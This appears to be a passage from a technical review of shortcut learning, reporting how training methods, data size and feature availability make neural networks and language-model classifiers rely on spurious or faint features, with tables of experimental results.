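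The training method also affects the bias. Models trained by stochastic gradient descent showed nearly the same bias with several different loss functions. Logistic regression trained with L-BFGS, a method that also uses an estimate of the loss's curvature, showed a weaker bias, and in fewer datasets. A support vector machine, another linear classifier, showed little bias when trained with a specialised solver, but the usual amount when trained with stochastic gradient descent.

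To test the explanation on real data, Leino and colleagues removed the weak features from trained models. They ranked features by their influence on the output, kept the most influential ones in each direction, and chose the cut-offs that gave the least bias without lowering accuracy on the training set. In image networks, the features were the inputs to the last layer.

| Data | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
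|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | 7.7% | 0.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Prostate | 47.3% | 10.0% | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 47.4% | 8.0% | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Colon | 23.1% | 22.6% | 58.5% | 58.7% |

For the prostate data, the paper reports an original accuracy of 52.7% in its results table but 57.7% in its text. Both are close to guessing, so removing features may have fixed a model that had failed to train instead of correcting a modest overweighting. The model overpredicted the majority class even though only 44.4% of the features lean towards it, so the number of features leaning each way cannot explain the bias. The CelebA result is better evidence, because that network worked reasonably well and lost almost all of its bias without losing accuracy.

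### Penalties on large weights

Many developers add a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting, but the penalty can move weight onto a shortcut. The simplest case is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse data in which the label depends only on a core feature, but a spurious feature is correlated with the core one. They measure reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core feature with one from an unrelated example and calculating how much the output still varies with the original label. Without a regularization penalty, and with enough data for the regression to have a single solution, this reliance is zero on average because the core feature already explains everything the spurious one could.

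A weight penalty is smaller when the model splits the weight between two correlated features than when it puts it all on one. Suppose both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the true weights are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one. According to their formula for large samples, an effective penalty of 0.1 changes these weights to 0.725 and 0.225. With a correlation of 0.5, the spurious feature would get only 0.05. Making the spurious feature more available also increases its influence. If it were twice as large and the correlation still 0.9, its typical contribution to the output would rise from 0.225 to 0.28.

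Developers usually choose the penalty that gives the lowest error on held-out data from the same source. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this penalty lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and rises as the penalty increases. The Bayes-optimal classifier would give that feature no weight, but with noisy labels and a limited sample, a model that gives it some weight predicts better on the training distribution. They also show that a simplified neural network with random, fixed first-layer weights behaves like ridge regression with a penalty that depends on the number of parameters, so the size of the model can account for part of the effect.

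*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) applies ridge regression to data from two groups. It defines amplification using errors instead of predicted classes. It compares the gap in test error between the groups under one shared model with the gap when each group has its own model.

For example, suppose a feature with a variance of 1 has a true weight of 1 in a group that makes up 90% of the data and 0 in the other group. Separate models could fit both groups perfectly. A shared linear model without a penalty gives the feature a weight of 0.9, so the squared error is 0.01 in the large group and 0.81 in the small one. The model therefore applies nearly the large group's full weight to a feature that is useless for the small group. In the theory, the gap in error also depends on the penalty and the training time, and adding parameters does not always close it. Bachoc and colleagues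 note that such results rely on exact solutions, which are not available for most neural networks.

### Many faint features that add up

A model can also rely heavily on minor features when the data are unlimited and every weight is optimal. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one strong feature and many faint ones. The strong feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each faint feature follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other.

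If the centres are at +0.1 and −0.1, the sign of a single faint feature matches the label about 54% of the time. The errors are independent, so they tend to cancel when a classifier adds the features up. The sum of 1,000 such features has a mean of 100 in the right direction and a standard deviation of about 32, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. About 270 faint features are enough to match the accuracy of the strong feature.

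The table shows how accurate the sum is before and after someone moves each faint feature against the label by 0.2, a fifth of its standard deviation.

| Faint features | Accuracy of their sum | After moving each by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 38% |
| 100 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The Bayes-optimal classifier also uses the strong feature, but this hardly helps. The strong feature counts for 2.9 in the classifier's score (the logarithm of the feature's odds), while the 1,000 faint features together contribute 20 on average, or 0.02 each. After the move, the faint features contribute −20 on average, and the classifier's accuracy is about 0.3%.

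Every highly accurate classifier for this data has the same problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error rate of δ on unchanged inputs is at most 19δ accurate after the worst such move. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unchanged inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate after the move. One that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both before and after, so avoiding the problem lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs by about five percentage points.

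These weights are correct for the training distribution and become wrong only if the features change together. Moving each faint feature by 0.2 in a random direction would leave accuracy at 99.9%. If every feature fell by 0.2 regardless of the label, as might happen with a new sensor, the classifier would get nearly all of one class wrong and still get the other right. Average accuracy would be about 50%, and worst-group accuracy would be 0.1%.

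Tsipras and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a linear classifier for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave some weight to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training, which trains a model on the most harmful small changes to its inputs, gave them none. Leaving these pixels out of ordinary training also made the classifier more robust but less accurate. They add that with limited data, some of the weight on these pixels could come from noise alone.

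A neural network can combine features in a way that makes it fragile, even when the data allow a more robust solution. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied data in which each class contains several clusters, each with its own distinguishing feature. They proved that gradient descent leads each hidden unit to respond to an average of these features instead of detecting them separately. A small change opposite to this average then affects all the features at once. Experiments on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10 supported the theory, and more detailed labels made the networks more robust.

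### Adversarial examples as faint features

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small to see, that makes a model give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these changes work by altering faint patterns that do predict the label. They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the label, and non-robust if a small change to the input can remove or reverse that correlation.

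They tested this by changing each CIFAR-10 training image slightly, so that a trained network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelling the image with that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, since a picture that still shows a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

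| Training labels | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Changed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Changed images, new class fixed for each original class | 43.7% |

Random guessing would score 10%. When the new class is fixed, the visible content of the images consistently points to the wrong answer, so anything the network learned from it would lower its score. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the network must have learned from the faint patterns and that those patterns also occur in ordinary images.

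*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published that year, found that the small changes can also carry traces of robust features. In the version with random labels, these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The version with fixed labels is less open to this objection. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, and it still did well on the original test set. Wallace treats the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors, which weakens the argument that its result must come from faint features in the changed images.

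Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples exploit no real features. Nakkiran designed changes to fool one network but not ten others with the same architecture. These changes fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard changes. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, accuracy on ordinary images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for standard changes.

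Nakkiran also constructed a case that resembles estimation error. The task is to tell black images from white ones, with some noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 images until it fitted even the wrong labels. Pixel changes of 0.01 then altered its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data produced a robust network.

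In response, Ilyas and colleagues said that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, have since measured how many do. They checked whether a change that fools one network also alters the predictions of four others that differ only in their random starting weights. Very small changes often exploited a quirk of one network, while larger ones mostly altered features that the networks shared. Slight rotations, crops and colour shifts restored the correct answer for about 86% of the examples designed to fool only one network, but about 95% of standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label. Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds of example to form a continuum.

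The usefulness of faint features also depends on how a network learns. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that need no labels. With the least successful method on CIFAR-10, robust features preserved 79% of the accuracy of networks trained on normal images, and non-robust features preserved only 31%. Li, Wang and colleagues regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to a particular way of training.

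Recent work looks for the cause in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one partly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that adversarial inputs activate many overlapping features at once, and that the overlap is about twice as large in ordinary models as in robust ones. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training reduces the overlap because the model stops representing non-robust features. On artificial data where the robust features were known, the model dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

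An ordinary network's use of faint but reliable patterns is correct when judged by its training distribution. The network overweights them only by the standard of a person who cannot see them, or of a user whose inputs someone may tamper with.

### Features with no relation to the label

Faint features carry some information about the label, but a network can also learn features that carry none, as *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed. In the paper's data, the core features determine the label completely. Each background feature has a value between 0 and 1 that is independent of the label, so the data contain no shortcut.

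The analysis covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Early in training, many units come to respond mostly to examples of one class. An example changes a unit's weights only if it activates the unit. Examples from the unit's own class increase its weight on a background feature, in proportion to the feature's value, and examples from the other class decrease it.

Suppose a background feature averages 0.5 in both classes, and a unit responds to 95% of the examples in its own class and 5% of those in the other. Examples from its own class push the feature's weight up by about 0.475, and examples from the other class push it down by about 0.025, so the weight grows even though the feature doesn't help tell the classes apart. In a linear network, every unit responds to every example, so the pushes cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network learns almost nothing about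 the background.

The unwanted weights do little harm as long as the background stays the same. Suppose a unit receives 1 from the core features and 0.8 from the background, so it outputs 1.8. If the background values become negative when the model is used, the output could fall to 0.2. If the background had contributed 1.2 instead of 0.8, the total would fall to −0.2, which the ReLU unit replaces with zero, and the core features would have no effect through that unit. The theorem shows that the error under such a shift stays large even when the training error is close to zero.

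More data would not fix this, because the network in the proof already sees fresh examples at every step. It becomes nearly as accurate as the Bayes-optimal classifier on the training distribution, but it relies on features that the optimal classifier ignores. Training pushes the network to learn a background feature in proportion to the feature's average value, so the theory applies mainly to features that are usually present, such as a bright background. It gives less reason to expect a network to learn a detail that averages zero.

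The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of CLIP, a large image model that remains relatively accurate under distribution shift. The copies matched CLIP on familiar data, but on variants of the ImageNet photograph collection they closed only about half the gap in robustness between standard models and CLIP. They argue that shortcuts cannot explain the remaining gap, because any shortcuts in CLIP's representations should affect CLIP and the copies similarly. Contamination is one possible explanation, but the comparison does not separate it from other causes.

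In a more specific test, they added red borders to CIFAR-10 images, unrelated to the labels. When visualised, the trained network's features differed clearly in colour from those of a network trained on the original images. They conjecture that training on very diverse data keeps irrelevant features but arranges them to interfere less with the core ones.

### Which conditions produce which error

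The example with many faint features helps to explain how training can favour strong signals and still give minor ones great influence. Gradient descent responds to the combined signal, and the faint features together form the most available signal in the data. A thousand features with centres 0.1 from zero act like one feature of size 3.2, while the strong feature has size 1. This ratio is close to the 3-to-1 ratio in the example of two features that always predict the label. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the faint features contribute 5 to the score on average, and the strong one contributes 0.45 when it is right.

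The outcome changes if the strong feature is ten times as large and never wrong. It then contributes 50 after the first step, and the gradient almost vanishes, so the thousand faint features stay at about a tenth of its influence. If the strong feature is just as large but wrong 5% of the time, its errors keep producing large gradients, and with enough data and training the faint features outweigh it.

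The amount of data determines how much of the weight on minor features is noise. Suppose the thousand minor features are pure noise and the strong feature has its original size. After one step on 100 examples, each noise feature has a random weight of about 0.05, as much as a faint but real feature would get. On new inputs, the noise features together add random variation of about 1.6 to the score. This is much larger than the strong feature's contribution of 0.45, and it reduces accuracy from 95% to about 60%. With 10,000 examples, the variation is only 0.16 and accuracy is almost 95%.

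| Conditions | Likely result | Does more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| An easy feature is almost always right, and the network can fit every example | The model neglects weaker signals, even perfectly reliable ones | Only if enough examples contradict the easy feature |
| Few examples and many noisy features | Weak or useless features get too much weight | Yes |
| A penalty on large weights, and a shortcut correlated with the core feature | Some weight moves to the shortcut | Yes, if the penalty shrinks too |
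| Many independent faint features, and a strong feature that is sometimes wrong | The faint features dominate, which is optimal until they shift together | No |
| A network with ReLU units, and irrelevant features that are usually present | The network learns the irrelevant features too | No |

The training objective also affects how much weight minor features get. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) studies models that learn what the inputs in each class look like, then use Bayes' theorem to find the most likely class. Such a model has to represent the whole input, so it cannot rely only on shortcuts, as a standard classifier can. It still has to weigh the features against each other, ideally giving more weight to those more consistently linked to the label.

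Several of these conditions can hold for the same model. The bird classifier may neglect webbed feet because of the background and still respond to a bright date stamp that appears in nearly every photograph. Cropping out the stamp could weaken the units that detect the bird.

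## Experiments with datasets built to contain competing features

Researchers rarely know how predictive each feature in a natural photograph is, and they can rarely make one feature easier to detect without changing others. Many therefore build their own datasets, where they can control both properties. They include two or more features, set how often each matches the label and how hard it is to detect, and train a network on the result. The features usually predict the same label during training, so researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone which ones the network uses.

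Researchers test which features a trained model relies on by changing those features in its inputs. They can shuffle one feature's values across examples and measure how far accuracy falls. They can also make two features point to different labels and see which one determines the prediction. For example, if a network relies only on colour, shuffling the shapes leaves its accuracy unchanged, and it labels a picture with class A's colour and class B's shape as A.

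Some studies also train a simple classifier, called a decoder, to predict a feature from the network's internal activity. A successful decoder shows that the information is present, but not that the network's answer depends on it.

### Easy features against hard ones

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Decoders could read all three features from the upper layers of two standard image networks even before the networks were trained. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

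They then trained the networks on images in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, as in the untrained networks. The less decodable of the two features was sometimes harder to decode than before training.

In a separate experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested which of two features a network relied on more. Each input was a list of 32 binary numbers. Half of them carried an easy feature that a linear rule could extract, and the other half carried a hard feature that required an XOR-like rule and matched the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy feature matched the label, then tested the network on data in which only one feature was informative. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time. The network was trained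 on just 256 examples, which matters because later studies found that the amount of data can change which feature a network relies on more.

Later work by Lampinen and colleagues also showed that decoding results need careful interpretation, because an easy feature can dominate a network's internal activity even when the network outputs a harder one just as accurately. Training on the hard feature first narrowed this gap in activity but didn't close it, so the order of learning is only part of the cause. *Representation biases* (2025) suggests that another part is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent.

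In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues measured how much networks relied on features by scrambling them. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. A linear feature, with one class above zero and the other below, needs one piece, while a feature that places the classes in five alternating bands needs four.

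In one test, Shah and colleagues trained a network on data in which one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all 249 complex features left the network's AUC at 1.0, meaning its scores still separated the classes perfectly, while scrambling the simple feature cut the AUC to 0.5, which is no better than chance. When the researchers removed the simple feature from their datasets, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy, so the earlier networks had not used features they were able to learn.

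The result was the same for images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Networks could rely on the simple feature even when it was less predictive. In another dataset, the simple feature alone allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks scored about 95% on new data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was scrambled. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the training examples that the simple feature misclassified without learning a rule that explained them.

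Shah and colleagues called this simplicity bias "extreme", and Morwani and colleagues later proved that it can be total when all the features are perfectly predictive. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the images of digits and vehicles and reports finding networks that use the vehicles. It treats the top-ranked components of a network as the network's most important features. Complete neglect of the vehicles is therefore not inevitable on this dataset, even though several standard techniques had failed to prevent it.

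### Suppression without labels

One feature can crowd out another even when training uses no labels. In contrastive learning, a network receives two altered copies of each image, for example with different crops and colours. Training rewards it for representing copies of the same image similarly and copies of different images differently. Any feature that survives the alterations can help match the copies, whether or not it is useful for anything else.

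Chen, Luo and Li (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, tested SimCLR, a contrastive method, on images that contained two handwritten digits. They kept one digit 20 pixels wide and varied the width of the other. After training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's representations to see how well it could identify each digit. The table shows the results for one setting of SimCLR, with ordinary supervised training for comparison.

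| Width of the second digit | Small digit, supervised | Small digit, SimCLR | Second digit, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 87.5% | 99.0% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 24.9% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 20.3% | 99.4% |

An untrained network scored 16.5% on the small digit, so SimCLR had learned almost nothing about it when the other digit was large. Accuracy fell less with another setting, but it still dropped to 39.9% at 80 pixels.

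Chen and colleagues also attached a random number to each image, written as a few extra binary channels that were the same in both copies. A few bits were enough to ruin what the network learned from the image itself. Twenty bits, for example, give about a million possible codes, so almost every image in a batch of 1,024 has its own. The network can then match the copies by code alone, which leaves little error to drive further learning and resembles gradient starvation. The extra bits did much less harm to a generative model, which learns to reconstruct its whole input.

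Later studies looked for the cause of feature suppression in both the task and the training method. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) argues that the choice of images to compare strongly affects which features are useful, and that optimising the usual contrastive loss does not in general prevent suppression. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) traces suppression partly to gradient descent's bias towards simpler solutions. Its theory suggests that larger representations and better image alterations would help.

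The problem also depends on the training objective. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) placed a random patch over a ninth of each image. SimCLR learned mostly about the patch, while a network trained with a different objective encoded both the patch and information about the content, such as the shapes of clothes.

### Separating availability from predictivity

The early experiments compared different kinds of features, such as colour and shape, so they could not show how much availability outweighs a given loss of predictivity. Hermann and colleagues designed a dataset in which they could set availability and predictivity separately.

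Each example starts with two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each number is drawn from a bell curve centred above zero for one class and below zero for the other. Moving the centres further from zero makes a feature more predictive. Centres 1.28 standard deviations from zero give a predictivity of 90%, and centres 1.04 standard deviations away give 85%.

The researchers then turn the two features into an input of 100 numbers. They multiply each feature by its own random direction and by an amplification factor, then add the results. Amplification raises a feature's availability without changing its predictivity. Extra nonlinear layers, which the researchers call nesting, lower availability.

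They trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them at 900 points that evenly covered the combinations of the two features. A reliance score is 1 if the predictions follow only the shortcut, −1 if they follow only the core feature, and 0 if they follow both equally. The measure of interest is then

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

If a core feature is right 90% of the time, a shortcut is right 85% of the time, and the correlation between them within each class is 0.6, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut.

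When the features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they could favour the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In the paper's example, the network had a shortcut bias of 0.53.

A network can have a positive bias and still follow the shortcut less often than the core feature. In the 90% and 85% example, the optimal classifier's reliance score is about −0.67. A network with a bias of 0.53 would score about −0.14, so it would rely on the shortcut far more than it should but still slightly less than on the core feature.

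The bias also depended on the network's architecture. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased. In another test, with equally predictive features, nonlinear networks were more biased than linear ones, and a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce the bias. The networks also favoured features that were less deeply nested, an effect similar to that of amplification.

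Hermann and colleagues then repeated the test with images. Each image contained a circle for the shortcut and a square for the core feature, and the colour of each shape showed the feature's value. They made the circle more available by enlarging it, up to five times its original area. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as it grew, even though both shapes were equally predictive. When the circle had four times the square's area, the model was still biased toward it even when it was less predictive than the square.

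### The kernel result

To explain these findings, Hermann and colleagues analysed very wide two-layer networks using the neural tangent kernel. They asked how sensitive the learned function is to a small change in the amplification of each feature. In a linear network, the sensitivities are always equal. In a ReLU network they differ, and the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

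amplification × distance of the class centres from zero.

For equally predictive features, this is always the more available one. If the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, their centres are at 1.28 and 1.04, so by this formula, amplifying the shortcut about 1.24 times as much as the core feature would reverse the order.

The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so a small change in amplification would barely make the difference visible. The proof also assumes that examples vary little within each class and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

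The result for linear networks is consistent with the earlier example, in which a feature three times as large contributed nine times as much to a linear model's score. Under the theorem's assumptions, a linear network learns a single pattern that combines both features, and the more amplified feature still contributes more to it. Changing the amplification in the way the theorem considers only rescales this pattern, so the measured sensitivities are zero for both features. The theorem therefore does not show that linear models give features the right weights.

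*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a case where a linear model does favour a shortcut. The core feature is always right, and the shortcut is right for a fraction α of the examples. The model learns the minority examples, where the shortcut is wrong, differently once the shortcut's size times (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's size. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, this happens when it is more than about 1.11 times as large as the core feature.

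In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, linear networks were relatively unbiased, probably because both features were noisy. When both features are noisy, their sizes stop mattering if training lasts long enough, as in the earlier two-feature example with noise.

### When complex features survive

In the images of digits and vehicles, the digit alone determined the label, so the network did not need the photograph. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) changed the design so that the digit only narrowed the choice of label. The labels were car, truck, cat and dog. Training images with the digit 1 showed either a car or a cat, so a network had to use the photograph to decide between them.

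Du then tested the network on new combinations of digits and photographs. When the digit was 1, the network predicted "car" or "cat" 99.73% of the time. It classified 99.00% of the dogs with this digit as cats. It had evidently used the digit to rule out two labels, then the photograph to choose the more similar of the remaining two.

Overall accuracy was only 49.24%, about what this strategy would produce, because the digit ruled out the correct label in half of the test images. But the network distinguished animals from vehicles 96.83% of the time, close to the 98.30% of a network trained on the photographs alone. It still used the complex feature within each group, although the simple feature took priority when the two conflicted.

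Du retrained only the last layer on images without the misleading link, which raised accuracy to 68.12%, still well below the 87.75% of the network trained on photographs alone. This suggests that the earlier layers had lost some of the detail needed to tell the four classes apart.

### How the amount of data changes the result

Networks can also move from a simple feature to a complex one as the training set grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by comparing learning to data compression. Suppose someone has all the inputs and we want to send them the labels in as few bits as possible. We can send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the information needed to correct its mistakes. The total length is

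bits to describe the rule + number of examples × bits per example to correct it.

The first part is fixed, while the second grows with the dataset. A simple rule is therefore better for a small dataset, but a more accurate rule can be better for a large one, even though its first part is larger.

These invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. A shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 89% of the time, which leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label. A rule based on the core feature takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1 bits per label. A third rule, which also uses complicated clues specific to the training data, takes 10,000 bits and makes no mistakes. The table shows the total number of bits for each rule, with the shortest in bold.

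| Training examples | Shortcut | Core feature | All clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **600** | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | **2,000** | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 50,100 | 11,000 | **10,000** |

The core feature is the best choice between 2,250 and 90,000 examples. If the simple shortcut were right about 97% of the time, it would leave only 0.2 bits of uncertainty per label, and the core feature would not become the best choice until 9,000 examples. More data can therefore make a model abandon a simple shortcut for the core feature, but even more data can lead it to a complicated shortcut.

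Marty and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one version of the task, the digit's shape determined the label, and its colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In the other version, shape was right 85% of the time, and a pattern in the last column of pixels indicated how to interpret the colour. The networks had to memorise 100 random patterns to use this clue. They relied on shape with moderate amounts of data and switched to the patterns as the dataset grew.

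Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. To estimate how hard each feature is to learn, the researchers trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative and added up the extra error the networks made while learning it. The theory uses these estimates to predict which feature a network will rely on when several compete, but it does not explain why one feature is harder to learn than another. The networks also switched between features more gradually than the theory predicts, because they could use two features at once near a switching point.

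The theory fits the results of Shah and colleagues. When the simple and complex features all predict the label perfectly, neither kind of rule needs corrections, so the simple rule needs fewer bits however much data there is. In the dataset with the weaker simple feature, that feature gave no information about the label in a tenth of the examples, so a rule based on it needs an average of 0.1 bits of corrections per label. Guessing needs 1 bit per label, so a complex rule would need about ten times as many examples to beat the simple feature as to beat guessing. This could explain why networks learned the complex features when they were alone but not when a simple feature was also present.

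Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found a similar effect of dataset size using features that depend on whether a hidden subset of bits has an odd or even sum. More bits make such a feature less available. The experiments paired two features and varied their number of bits and predictivity. With 80,000 or more examples, both a simple network and a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learned to use the more predictive feature in every case, but with fewer examples they sometimes did not.

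More data did not always help. Paren also trained a transformer on a single feature of 18 bits that was always right. It reached 75.7% accuracy on new data with 8,000 examples, but only 50.1%, no better than chance, with 80,000 examples and the same number of training steps. When the number of steps grew with the dataset, it reached 100%. A network can therefore miss a complex feature because training ended too soon, even if the data would justify learning it.

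Transformers handled unreliable features better than the simple networks did, but hard-to-extract features worse. This comparison is weak evidence about transformers in general, because the models also differed in size, learning rate and regularisation.

### From planted features to natural data

These experiments can show what causes a network to rely on a feature. When Hermann and colleagues enlarge a circle without changing how well it predicts the label, any rise in the network's reliance on it must come from its size. In natural images, larger objects may also be sharper, more central or more closely related to the label, so the effect of size is harder to isolate.

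These experiments are much weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers chose features that would compete. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images are not fully realistic, and Du expects such a strict order of features to be hard to observe in practice. Real inputs also contain many overlapping features that are only partly predictive, which the theory of Marty and colleagues does not yet cover. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), researchers have applied existing measures of simplicity bias mainly to simple models and inputs with few dimensions.

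Hermann and colleagues moved closer to natural data by training ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird matched the label in 99% of images. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing parts of the background or turning the background grey all improved accuracy on these images. Networks trained to classify celebrity faces as attractive or not were similarly oversensitive to whether the person was smiling. But the researchers chose which features would compete and how often they would agree, so the results do not show how common such strong shortcuts are in ordinary datasets.

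## Experiments on training language models and reward models

The features of a text are harder to control than a planted circle or square. A passage has a language, a tone, a length and a subject, and its statements may be true or false. Researchers can still test these features the same way, by pairing two of them in the training texts and separating them in the test.

A language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. The model already represents many features of text before fine-tuning, so these experiments mostly test which of those features it comes to rely on.

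### A strength score for text features

In 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran contests between 37 features of text. Each feature has two values. For example, a passage can be in Spanish or English, contain code or not, sound confident or hedged, and include a false claim or not. Some features are marks that a program inserts, such as the word "walnut" or a random string of characters.

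The researchers could build datasets for 663 pairs of features. In each training set, the two features always occurred together. For example, one class might contain only Spanish passages with code, and the other only English prose. A classifier trained on these passages can use language, code or both. To find out which it used, the researchers tested it on Spanish prose and English code. They also repeated the experiment with each pairing reversed, training on English code and Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 comparisons.

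Both features predict the label perfectly in every contest, so how well they predict it cannot explain which one wins. One language model wrote most of the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes, and another checked that each passage had the intended features. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights.

The researchers measured each result in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the classifier assigns Spanish prose to the Spanish-code class with log-odds of 7, and English code to the English-prose class with log-odds of 5. Both answers follow language instead of code, so language beats code by an average of 6, which corresponds to a probability of 99.8%.

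Each feature then gets a single strength score, chosen so that the differences between scores match the measured results as closely as possible:

margin of feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

Elo ratings in chess work similarly, because the expected result of a game depends only on the difference between the players' ratings. If language has a strength of 8 and code has a strength of 2, language should beat code by a margin of 6. If hedging has a strength of −1, code should beat it by 3 and language should beat it by 9. We can predict the margin of 9 without training a classifier on language and hedging together.

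The researchers tested the scores by leaving out one pair of features at a time, recalculating the scores from the other pairs and predicting which feature would win in the missing pair. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs when they fine-tuned the whole model and 96.5% when they used probes (also called decoders), which leave the model unchanged. The results were also close to transitive. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

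Some of the strongest features affected the whole passage, such as its language or the use of leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest between features, lying coincided with emotional language in the classifier's training data. The classifier then received an unemotional passage about ocean tides in which every sentence was false, including a claim that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. It still put the passage in the unemotional class, with log-odds of 5.6, or a probability of 99.6%.

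This is a practical problem for anyone who trains a classifier to detect lies. If most of the lies in the training data share a tone or format, the classifier may learn to detect that tone or format instead, and a test on similar data would not reveal the problem.

The weakness may come partly from the model's size, since a small model cannot always detect false statements. All the safety-related features were stronger in a fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, which is about 16 times as large, with a large gain for harmfulness and smaller gains for the others.

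### Probes, fine-tuning and naming the feature

For probes, a feature's strength depends mostly on how much it changes the model's average internal activity. Much as in the earlier example of two features, suppose language shifts the average activity by 3 in one direction and code shifts it by 1 in another. The two shifts always occur together in training, so the probe learns their sum. On Spanish prose, language contributes 3 × 3 = 9 towards the Spanish class and the absence of code contributes 1 × 1 = 1 towards the other, so the probe classifies by language with a margin of 8.

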